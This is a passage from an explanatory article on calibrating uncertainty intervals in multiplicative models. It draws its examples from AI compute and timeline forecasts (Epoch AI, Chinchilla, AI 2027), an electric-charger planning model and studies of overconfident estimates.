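The multipliers are accurate only for small changes. Because compute depends on 1/β, lowering β by two standard deviations, to 0.18, raises the requirement by 10 OOM, while raising β by two standard deviations lowers the requirement by only 5 OOM. The real distribution therefore has a longer upper tail than the squaring rule implies.

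### What Epoch AI did with the result

Epoch AI regards this requirement as a soft upper bound, since a developer might find a route to transformative AI that needs less compute than imitating human text. It therefore moved each value two sevenths of the way towards 10²⁵ FLOP, measured in orders of magnitude. In the hand calculation, this lowers the middle from about 10³⁴ to 3 × 10³¹ FLOP. It also narrows the 90% interval from 26 to 19 OOM, even though doubts about whether the method overestimates the requirement are a reason for more uncertainty. Epoch AI also adjusted the distribution because training runs of around 10²⁵ FLOP had not produced transformative AI.

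The simulation then compares the required compute with affordable compute. It draws growth rates for spending, algorithms and hardware specialisation once per run and keeps them fixed, so an error in a rate persists throughout the run. A few inputs are single numbers, including current spending and a price of $5,000 for a top chip. The published output has a 10th percentile of 2025, a median of 2029 and a 90th percentile of 2084. Convergence Analysis described an earlier version with a median of 2033.

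A range for a growth rate can still be too narrow. In October 2023, Epoch AI changed its 80% interval for yearly growth in training spending from 34% to 91% to a non-overlapping interval of 146% to 246%. The first interval was based on the trend for the very largest training runs, and the second on the trend for all significant runs. Each covered uncertainty about the slope of its trend, but not the possibility that it was the wrong trend to use.

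### The Chinchilla confidence intervals

DeepMind's researchers used their fitted exponents to calculate a = β ÷ (α + β), the power that sets how fast the best model size grows with compute. They gave it a confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found this interval implausibly narrow. They recovered 245 training runs from one of the study's figures, set aside five outliers and refitted the law. To measure the uncertainty, they used the bootstrap, which treats the data as a stand-in for the population. They drew 240 runs at random from the remaining 240, allowing repeats, refitted the law, and did this 4,000 times. The standard error of a was 0.018, so an 80% interval would be about 0.05 wide, or fifty times the published width.

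Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so an interval fifty times narrower would need 2,500 (50²) times as many training runs. That comes to 600,000 runs, while DeepMind had reported just over 400.

One of the Chinchilla study's lead authors later confirmed that the fitting program had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the program stopped before reaching the best fit. It also stopped early in each bootstrap refit. The parameters hardly moved from their starting values, so the refits gave nearly identical estimates.

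The widening factor k for this interval was therefore about 50, far higher than for any of the human judges discussed above. The corrected estimate of a, 0.513, was also well outside the published interval. The faulty fit implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, whereas the corrected fit gives about 20, which is consistent with DeepMind's two other methods and with the ratio it used to train Chinchilla.

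Rounding also introduced error. The paper printed β as 0.28, but a comment in its source file had 0.2849. For a model trained on 100 billion tokens, the rounded value makes the data term 13% too large. The Direct Approach uses the rounded value and extrapolates much further, so the missing 0.0049 doubles its compute requirement.

*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) has since repeated the check with 115 runs decoded from the Chinchilla paper at much higher precision. Its interval for a is about 0.045 wide, so errors in reading the figure didn't cause the earlier result. Sun and Xiao also reproduced the narrow interval by starting every bootstrap refit from the finished fit instead of fitting it afresh, which they describe as a common shortcut.

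Even a correctly calculated standard error covers only part of the uncertainty. When Besiroglu and colleagues put the five outliers back, β rose from 0.366 to 0.452, an increase of more than four times its standard error of 0.02. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) fitted a different law, with separate terms for a model's width and depth, to 235 of the reconstructed runs and got 0.34 ± 0.01. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) tested fitting methods on noisy artificial data with a known right answer. With the Chinchilla paper's own formulation, the largest errors in a reached 44%. A research team usually runs such a study only once and can't tell whether its fit is one of the bad ones.

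Estimates of β from the same experiments range from 0.285 to 0.452, depending on the analyst's choices. Compared with that range, Epoch AI's standard deviation of 0.05 doesn't look too wide.

### Drawing fitted parameters separately

The ranges for A and B, however, were too narrow. Epoch AI used 411 for B, with a standard deviation of 25. The corrected fit gives 2,085, with a standard error of 1,293, which is 67 of Epoch AI's standard deviations away. Yet entering all the corrected values lowers the hand-calculated requirement by only about 2 orders of magnitude, a quarter of its log spread.

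This is possible because the fitted parameters offset each other. Changing β alone to its corrected value lowers the requirement by 4.3 OOM, and then changing B raises it by 1.9. B is the data term for a model trained on a single token, far fewer than the 5 billion to 500 billion tokens in the experiments. If β is higher, B must be higher too, or the curve will not fit the data.

Similarly, the fits with and without the outliers have values of B that differ sixfold, but they predict almost the same loss near the middle of the experiments. For a model with a billion parameters and 50 billion training tokens, one predicts 2.43 and the other 2.44.

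Drawing the parameters independently ignores this. With A fixed at 306, moving α from 0.29 to 0.39 changes the size term for a billion-parameter model from 0.75 to 0.09. DeepMind trained models of about that size, so the data rule out most of this range. A simulation that draws A and α separately will include many curves that are far from the measured losses, as happened with the crack-growth equation.

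To see how much this widens the output, suppose each curve must instead pass through the middle of the data. An error in an exponent then matters only over the distance extrapolated beyond that point, so the multiplier for α falls from 44 to about 18, and the one for β from 65 to about 27.

| | Drawn separately | Tied to the data |
|---|---|---|
| Spread from the scaling law | 4.0 OOM | 1.6 OOM |
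| Total log spread | 8.0 OOM | 7.1 OOM |
| Width of 90% interval | 26 OOM | 23 OOM |

Independent draws therefore make the scaling law's contribution about 2.4 times too wide, but the total only 12% too wide, because most of the total width comes from the two judge inputs. The extra width may happen to cover some real uncertainty about the law. Epoch AI calls its parameter values illustrative and highly speculative, partly because the law is based on internet text instead of scientific papers, and the law might also fail over such a long extrapolation. But independent draws are a poor way to represent this uncertainty, because they add it even to losses that DeepMind measured.

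A modeller can avoid the problem by keeping the complete set of parameters from each bootstrap refit and drawing whole sets. The refits also show which parameters are correlated. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026) ran 1,500 refits for a different scaling law and found only weak correlations between some coefficients and almost none for another.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years. The timelines model behind it forecasts when a company will have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task its best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of the model's two versions extrapolates the time horizon of AI agents, meaning the length of tasks they can complete with 80% success.

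If each doubling of the horizon takes equally long, the wait is a product:

months = doubling time × number of doublings

The model also allows for doublings that get faster, each taking d times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes T, n doublings take T × (1 − dⁿ) ÷ (1 − d). d works like an uncertain exponent because the doubling time is multiplied by d again at each further doubling. The next table uses the model's middle value for T, 4.5 months. Sixteen doublings take the horizon from 15 minutes to about eight working years.

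| d | Months for 16 doublings | Months for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | infinite |
| 0.95 | 50 | 90 |
| 0.9 | 37 | 45 |
| 0.85 | 28 | 30 |

The doubling time and the horizon needed for a superhuman coder both had lognormal distributions. The starting horizon was fixed at 15 minutes. Each run had a 45% chance of using doublings that get faster, and in those runs d was always 0.9.

A physicist who writes as titotal objected that neither the starting horizon nor d had a range, even though d was among the most influential parameters in the model. The physicist also argued that the model's intervals, though wide, severely understated the uncertainty. Six curves that titotal drew through similar data gave arrival times for superhuman coders ranging from less than a year away to never.

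*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, written by the model's developers, accepts that many curves fit the data and that the model underestimates uncertainty "to some extent". It says that a range for the starting horizon would be plausible but would have little effect.

The arithmetic supports them on the starting horizon. The 80% interval for the doubling time was 2.5 to 9 months, a width ratio of 3.6. If the starting horizon could be anything from 7.5 to 30 minutes, then with d at 0.9 the wait would be between 32 and 42 months instead of 37. Under the squaring rule, the output's width ratio would rise only from 3.6 to 3.7.

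This calculation assumes that a lower starting horizon goes with a slower first doubling. The paper's argument for this link is that the speed of doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. If a simulation drew the two independently, halving the starting horizon would add less than one month to the wait instead of five. So a simulation needs to give the starting horizon a range and also draw it jointly with the doubling time.

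titotal's objection to the fixed d is stronger, since changing d from 0.9 to 0.95 adds more than a year. But the model wasn't as certain about d as the single number suggests. Another 45% of its runs had doublings of constant length, which is the same as setting d to 1, and the remaining 10% had doublings that get slower. With T's range and this mixture already included, giving d an 80% interval of 0.85 to 0.95 in the faster-doubling runs would widen the log spread of the wait by only about 4%.

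The errors that moved the forecast most were in the formulas. The model assumes that AI speeds up AI research by a factor of 1.1 at the start and 8.5 once there is a superhuman coder. For the halfway point, the code used the geometric mean of these factors, 3.06. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of the gains over normal speed, 0.1 and 7.5, and add 1, which gives a factor of 1.87. Correcting this error alone moved the median nine months later. With the other corrections and improvements, the median under Lifland's settings moved from August 2027 to November 2029, nearly doubling the wait from April 2025, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. No range for any input would have accounted for this change.

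### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its earlier model with the *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model covers the path from today's systems to superintelligence in a single simulation and treats d as uncertain, with a median of 0.92. Only some of its parameter values are based on data, and the rest are intuitive guesses.

Some inputs are now drawn jointly. The parameters that control how quickly AI improves at coding are correlated with those for "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments. Successive doublings of AI's effect on research accelerate at least as sharply as they did in the AI 2027 model in 17% of all runs, but in 35% of the runs that reach a superhuman coder in 2027. Part of the difference arises because some parameters directly affect both when a superhuman coder arrives and how fast the takeoff is afterward. Drawing the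 correlated parameters independently would have made an early start followed by a rapid takeoff look less likely than the authors believe it is.

Fitting several parameters to one short trend causes the same difficulty here as in the Chinchilla law. With Kokotajlo's settings, replacing accelerating doublings with constant ones delays full automation of coding by five years, to 2034. But if the doubling time is also set to the recent pace of about four months, the date becomes 2030. Recent fast progress could mean that doublings are accelerating or that they have settled at a shorter length, so a simulation should not draw d and the doubling time independently.

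The new model's median date for a superhuman coder is about five years later than the old model's, and the old median is now the 9th percentile. Comparing the two models at their median settings, the AI Futures Project attributes about one year of the shift to revised parameter estimates, another to slower projected growth in computing power and staff, and the other three to changes in the model's structure. For example, the old model left out diminishing returns to software research and the need for computing power to run experiments.

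Adding inputs does not necessarily widen or improve the output interval. METR found that the AI Futures Model's conclusions are fairly robust to simplification. In METR's own smaller model, the median date depends most on how quickly returns to software research diminish and how slowly automation spreads, while the other parameters have modest effects.

Lifland also adjusts the output by hand for mistakes and missing factors. With Lifland's settings, the model has a median of late 2030 for full automation of coding and a 90th percentile of 2062. After the adjustment, Lifland's forecast has a 10th percentile of mid-2027, a median of mid-2032 and a 90th percentile of 2085. Most of the 23 years added to the 90th percentile come from moving the median. Measured from the end of 2025, the 90th percentile is about 7 times as far away as the median before the adjustment and about 9 times as far after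 it. This widens the upper half of the interval by only about 10% on the log scale, a k of 1.1.

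## Checking and widening an output interval

Lifland adjusted the output of the AI Futures Model by judgement. Anyone who builds a multiplicative model, or has to judge someone else's, can check its interval more systematically:

1. List the inputs that are single numbers, and give each one a range.
2. Calculate each input's share of the output's squared log spread.
3. Recalculate the output with every log spread multiplied by 1.5, and again by 2.4.
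4. Recalculate it with one shared error across related inputs.
5. State a 90% interval for the output directly and compare it with the calculated one. (Write this interval down before doing anything else, because it is only useful if its author hasn't seen the model's answer.)
6. Report which conclusions survive.

The multipliers 1.5 and 2.4 are the right corrections for 90% intervals that contain the truth about 73% and 50% of the time.

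### The six steps on one model

Suppose an engineer forecasts how many public chargers for electric cars a town will need in ten years. The town has 20 now, and its grid connection can supply 1,000.

chargers = households × electric cars per household × energy per car × public share ÷ energy per charger

The energy figures are in kilowatt-hours (kWh) a day, and the public share is the share of charging that drivers do at public chargers.

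| Input | 90% interval | Middle | Width in OOM | Squared | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Households | 16,000 to 25,000 | 20,000 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 2% |
| Electric cars per household | 0.3 to 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 20% |
| Energy per car | 4 to 9 kWh | 6 kWh | 0.35 | 0.12 | 7% |
| Public share | 5% to 45% | 15% | 0.95 | 0.91 | 51% |
| Energy per charger | 40 to 160 kWh | 80 kWh | 0.60 | 0.36 | 20% |

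The middle estimate is 135 chargers.

**Step 1.** The engineer originally entered energy per charger as 80 kWh, the average at the town's existing chargers, which gave an output interval of 34 to 540. Future chargers might be much faster or stand idle more often, so the engineer replaces 80 kWh with the range in the table. The output interval becomes 29 to 630, with a width ratio of 22.

**Step 2.** The public share accounts for half the squared spread. Learning it exactly would cut the output's width ratio from 22 to 9, while learning the exact number of households would cut it only to 21.

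**Step 3.** Multiplying every log spread by 1.5 gives an interval of 13 to 1,370 chargers. Multiplying by 2.4 gives 3 to 5,500.

Widening also gives weight to impossible values. The public share can't exceed 100%, but its lognormal distribution puts 3% of its probability above that limit when k is 1.5, and 12% when k is 2.4. The engineer should cut off this part and rescale the rest. That lowers the chance of needing more than 1,000 chargers from 8% to 6% in the first case and from 19% to about 12% in the second. A k of 2.4 also produces an upper end of 3.2 electric cars per household, which is implausible but possible. The engineer should keep it unless there is evidence against it, because widening is meant to allow for surprises.

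**Step 4.** The number of electric cars and the public share both depend on whether people without a driveway buy electric cars. If they do, both inputs will be high. If the inputs have a correlation of 0.5, the extra term in the sum of squares is 2 × 0.5 × 0.60 × 0.95, or 0.57, and the interval widens from 29–630 to 23–800. In a simulation, the engineer would draw one extra random number per run and use it to shift both inputs.

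Independent errors in different inputs partly cancel, and the squaring rule already allows for this. It gives a width ratio of 22, whereas multiplying the ends gives 506. Shared errors cancel only if they push the output in opposite directions. For example, if widespread ownership also kept each charger busier, energy per charger would rise too. Because the model divides by energy per charger, that rise would offset the effect of the other two inputs. With a correlation of 0.5 among all three, the interval would be 34 to 540, narrower than if the inputs were independent.

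Inputs can share an error even when they are unrelated. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers to 529 estimation questions from 15 models with downloadable weights. Every model tended to guess too high for small quantities and too low for large ones, with the crossover typically near two million. On the fitted trends, a model would underestimate a quantity of one billion by a factor of roughly 4 to 20. Multiplying several very large inputs estimated by such a model would therefore compound the underestimates.

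Asking the same model again doesn't help much. Averaging thirty of its answers reduced the typical error by only 1.7%. If the answers to each question had been unbiased and independent, the reduction would have been at least 74%.

**Step 5.** Before building the model, the engineer had guessed that the town would need 20 to 2,000 chargers. That interval is 2.0 OOM wide, compared with 1.34 for the calculated one. If the guess is lognormal, it implies a 12% chance that the grid connection will be too small, while the model gives 1.6%.

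The direct guess tests whether the engineer's estimates are consistent, but it can't serve as a correction because it may be no better calibrated than the inputs. If the calculated interval is narrower and the engineer learned something while building the model, such as the number of households, the narrower interval may be justified. Otherwise, one of the two intervals misstates what the engineer believes, and the next step is to look for the input range that is too narrow. A direct interval much narrower than the calculated one also needs explaining, since the engineer may know something about the total that the separate inputs don't reflect. The test doesn't work if the modeller set the input ranges to reach a chosen total, as Cotra did.

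**Step 6.** The table collects the results, without the cut-off at 100%.

| Version | 90% interval | Chance that 20 chargers are enough | Chance that 1,000 are too few |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per charger fixed | 34 to 540 | 1% | 0.8% |
| All inputs have ranges | 29 to 630 | 2% | 1.6% |
| Spreads × 1.5 | 13 to 1,370 | 9% | 8% |
| Spreads × 2.4 | 3 to 5,500 | 20% | 19% |
| Shared error | 23 to 800 | 4% | 3% |
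| Shared error, spreads × 1.5 | 9 to 1,930 | 12% | 11% |

The town will probably need more chargers than it has, since the chance is at least 80% in every row. Suppose the council wants no more than a 5% risk that the grid connection is too small. The connection meets that limit with the stated ranges, even with the shared error, but fails whenever the spreads are widened. The engineer should therefore say that this conclusion depends on the input ranges being about right. The advice to study the public share first depends less on those ranges. Widening every input equally doesn't change the shares, and another input would overtake the public share only if it needed a k at least 1.6 times as large as the public share's.

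An interval as wide as 3 to 5,500 is still informative because it supports the first conclusion. There is also evidence that widening can make intervals more useful on balance. Epstein and colleagues used questions with known answers to measure how far language models' intervals needed to extend, then widened the intervals for new questions by that amount. Hit rates rose to nearly the stated levels. The Winkler score, which penalises width as well as misses, improved by about 25% for 90% intervals and 59% for 99% intervals.

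The engineer should publish both the original output interval and the widened one. In *Statistics of Past Errors as a Source of Safety Factors*, Shlyakhter recommends applying a safety factor only after calculating the uncertainty in the standard way, and stating the factor clearly so that readers can reverse it. Shlyakhter accepts that a default factor ignores the quality of the particular study. A reader who thinks the engineer's ranges are unusually careful can use the original interval instead.

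### Does splitting an estimate into factors help?

Step 5 is necessary because products of estimates are not reliably better than direct guesses. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) compared the two methods using 280 people and ten problems. They randomly assigned people to estimate each quantity directly or to estimate several factors, which the researchers then multiplied.

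Splitting the problem into factors helped most with large, unfamiliar numbers. For the number of car accidents in the United States each year, direct estimates were typically off by a factor of 93, and products of the estimated factors by a factor of 1.9. Products were more accurate for five of the six quantities in the millions or above, though for two of those the difference could easily have been chance. Products were less accurate for three of the four smaller quantities. For the number of Argentines who move to the United States each year, direct estimates were off by a factor of 4.9 and products by a factor of 47. People disagreed about each factor as much as about the total, so splitting the problem gave them nothing easier to estimate.

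The participants also stated how likely their answers were to be within 10% of the truth. Those who estimated directly expected 39% of their answers to be that close, but 11% were. Those who estimated factors expected 33%, but 9% were. Splitting the problem into factors therefore reduced overconfidence only from 28 to 24 percentage points. This evidence is indirect because the experiment didn't ask for 90% intervals, but it gives little reason to expect that splitting a problem will fix their width.

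Other studies split yes-or-no questions instead of quantities. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* describes two experiments with 32 general knowledge questions. Business students gave more accurate and more consistent probabilities when they first considered a related event and estimated the probability under each of its outcomes. But that procedure takes a weighted average, so errors don't multiply. The forum post *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* quotes a 2006 review that found surprisingly few controlled tests of splitting. According to the review, splitting can reduce accuracy when the parts are less familiar than the whole or when the extra questions tire people out.

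Results for language models are mixed too. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 38 prompts on four models and 100 forecasting questions. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. A prompt asking for a Fermi estimate, which breaks a problem into rough parts, raised the score by 0.008, and one asking the model to decompose the event raised it by 0.007. Neither difference was statistically significant. The Fermi prompt also moved the average forecast from 13 percentage points away from 50% to 17 points away, so forecasts became more extreme without becoming more accurate.

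In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had a model research and forecast three to five sub-questions before answering the main one. On 500 questions, the Brier score fell from 0.141 to 0.132, an improvement. All of it came from better calibration, while the forecasts became slightly worse at separating events that happened from events that didn't. The gain may have little to do with splitting the question, because the sub-questions also brought in additional research, some of it two days newer, and the final model weighed the answers instead of multiplying them.

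### Extreme misses

Step 3 widens the curve but keeps it normal. This may be good enough for a 90% interval, but past errors suggest that it understates the chance of extreme misses.

Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, compared old measurements in nuclear and particle physics with much more precise later ones. For example, the 1961 value for the mass of the electron was 3.3 of its stated standard errors away from the 1990 value. Between 15% and 30% of the old values were off by more than two standard errors, compared with the 5% or so expected if the stated errors had been right and normally distributed. About 5% were off by more than four, roughly 700 times as many as expected. Shlyakhter had already excluded misses of more than ten standard errors as probable blunders.

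No single k makes a normal curve fit both the 20% of errors beyond two stated standard errors and the observed 5% beyond four. A k of 1.56 matches the 20% but puts only 1% of errors beyond four, while a k of 2.04 matches the 5% but puts 33% beyond two. Shlyakhter also tested a widened normal curve and found that it fitted the data very poorly.

This pattern could arise because k varies from one estimate to the next. Suppose 80% of intervals are the right width and 20% are four times too narrow. Then 16% of errors exceed two stated log spreads and 6% exceed four, which is close to the physics data. Nearly all of the extreme misses come from the too-narrow intervals, and an average k understates how narrow those are.

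In Shlyakhter's model, k varies smoothly. Each estimate's k is 1 plus a random amount, and a parameter u sets the typical size of that amount. When u is 0, the errors are normal. When u is 1, which fits the physics data, the tails are roughly exponential, and a 95% interval has to reach 3.8 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96. A stated 90% interval then contains the truth 67% of the time, the same as with normal errors and a k of 1.69. But 0.8% of errors exceed six stated log spreads, compared with 0.04% for those normal errors.

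Forecasts did worse than measurements. For United Nations population projections and US energy projections, u was about 3, assuming that forecasters meant their high and low figures to bound a 68% range. If they meant a higher confidence level, they were even more overconfident. Energy forecasts made in 1987 for 1990 had smaller errors than those made in 1983, but also narrower ranges, so surprises were just as common. The energy figures leave out about a quarter of the projections because their errors were more than 100 times the stated uncertainty (Shlyakhter, 1994, *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*).

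*Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016), a larger and newer study, found the same problem in 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in medicine, physics and other fields. Disagreements of five standard errors were up to 100,000 times as frequent as a normal curve predicts.

### How heavy tails combine in a product

If the errors are independent and have finite variance, multiplying several inputs makes the tails lighter. An extreme miss in the output then usually requires several bad intervals at once, or one bad enough to outweigh the rest. The next table shows the share of errors larger than a given number of stated log spreads, using the same mixture, in which one interval in five is four times too narrow.

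| Error larger than | One input | Product of four equal inputs | Normal curve with k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 log spreads | 16% | 26% | 32% |
| 4 log spreads | 6.3% | 6.0% | 4.6% |
| 8 log spreads | 0.9% | 0.17% | 0.006% |

As the number of inputs grows, the product approaches a normal curve with a k of 2, because the average squared k is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 16 = 4. Moderate misses become more common and extreme ones rarer. But with four inputs, errors beyond eight log spreads are still nearly 30 times as common as under that curve.

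The tails average out less when one input dominates. In the charger model, the public share accounts for half of the squared spread, so the five inputs thin the tails only about as much as three equal inputs would. The tails also average out less if the same person is overconfident about every input, because then the too-narrow intervals occur together.

For some distributions, the tails don't average out at all. The Lévy distributions that Shlyakhter describes keep the same shape however many independent errors one adds. They could describe a process in which analysts allow for the errors they consider important but occasionally overlook a much larger one, such as using the wrong model. Bailey found that one of these distributions, the Cauchy, was close to many of the observed errors. On the log scale, the sum of four equally wide, independent Cauchy errors is four times as wide as each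 of them, whereas the sum of four such normal errors is only twice as wide. If errors in forecast inputs behaved like Cauchy errors, the squaring rule would fail even for independent inputs.

To include heavy tails in a simulation, the engineer can draw one value of k in each run and multiply every input's deviation by it. With u at 1, the charger interval becomes 8 to 2,400. Drawing a separate k for each input would assume that the engineer's overconfidence about one input is unrelated to overconfidence about the others.

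### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | 90% interval | Chance that 1,000 chargers are too few |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 to 630 | 1.6% |
| Widen every input by 1.5 | 13 to 1,370 | 8% |
| Widen only the public share by 1.5 | 19 to 970 | 5% |
| Add a model-error factor of 1/3 to 3 | 20 to 900 | 4% |
| Mix with a second model | 39 to 1,380 | 9% |
| Heavier tails with u = 1 | 8 to 2,400 | 11% |

Widening every input is the simplest remedy and the easiest to reverse. It makes sense when all the ranges come from the same person's judgement. Widening only the dominant inputs takes less work and often has almost the same effect. If the engineer widened the three dominant inputs by 1.5 and left the other two alone, the interval would be 14 to 1,290. However, this approach can miss an input whose range is badly understated, because that input may not look dominant.

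Neither remedy addresses errors in the formula. The charger model divides daily energy use by what a charger delivers in a day, but the town may need more chargers because many drivers may want to plug in at six in the evening. A separate factor with a middle value of 1 can represent such errors, but its range is another guess. Here, a range of 1/3 to 3 has less effect than multiplying every spread by 1.5, and matching that effect would take a range of about 1/5.6 to 5.6. The factor should be centred on 1 only if the errors could raise or lower the result. If the engineer knows that evening queues will raise the requirement, correcting the formula is better than widening the interval.

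The second model in the table estimates the requirement from towns where electric cars are already common. It has the same log spread as the first but centres on 400 chargers. Mixing the two models with a weight of 50% each widens the interval only moderately but moves it upwards, so the risk to the grid connection rises more than fivefold.

Mixing models helps only if they make different mistakes. When Fortuna and Bertalanič combined five language models of similar accuracy, the error was 6.6% lower than for teams made of copies of one model, but no mixture did better than its most accurate member. Models can also agree by coincidence. Shlyakhter describes two climate models that predicted almost the same warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, 4.0°C and 4.2°C. They differed on the effects of clouds and of ice, but these differences happened to offset each other, so the agreement made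 neither prediction more trustworthy.

Heavier tails matter most for rare outcomes. In the same paper, Shlyakhter treats global warming as a product of population, energy use per person, emissions per unit of energy and warming per unit of carbon dioxide. For the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, the level with about a 1% chance of being exceeded rose from 5°C with normal errors to more than 10°C with u at 1. Shlyakhter's other worked example, the cancer risk to children who swallow soil containing benzene, used heavier tails for the whole product. The resulting 95th percentile was close to the product of the cautious ends of the four uncertain inputs, though Shlyakhter calls this a coincidence.

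If the modeller has a record of similar estimates with known outcomes, fitting the correction to that record is better than using a default. Epstein and colleagues did this by adding a fixed amount to both ends of each interval. Han and Budescu (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, developed a method that adjusts a forecaster's whole distribution with a single parameter. Such a correction works only if the new estimates resemble the old ones. The engineer could collect a record from earlier forecasts for roads, schools and water supply, but could learn little from it about errors specific to electric cars.
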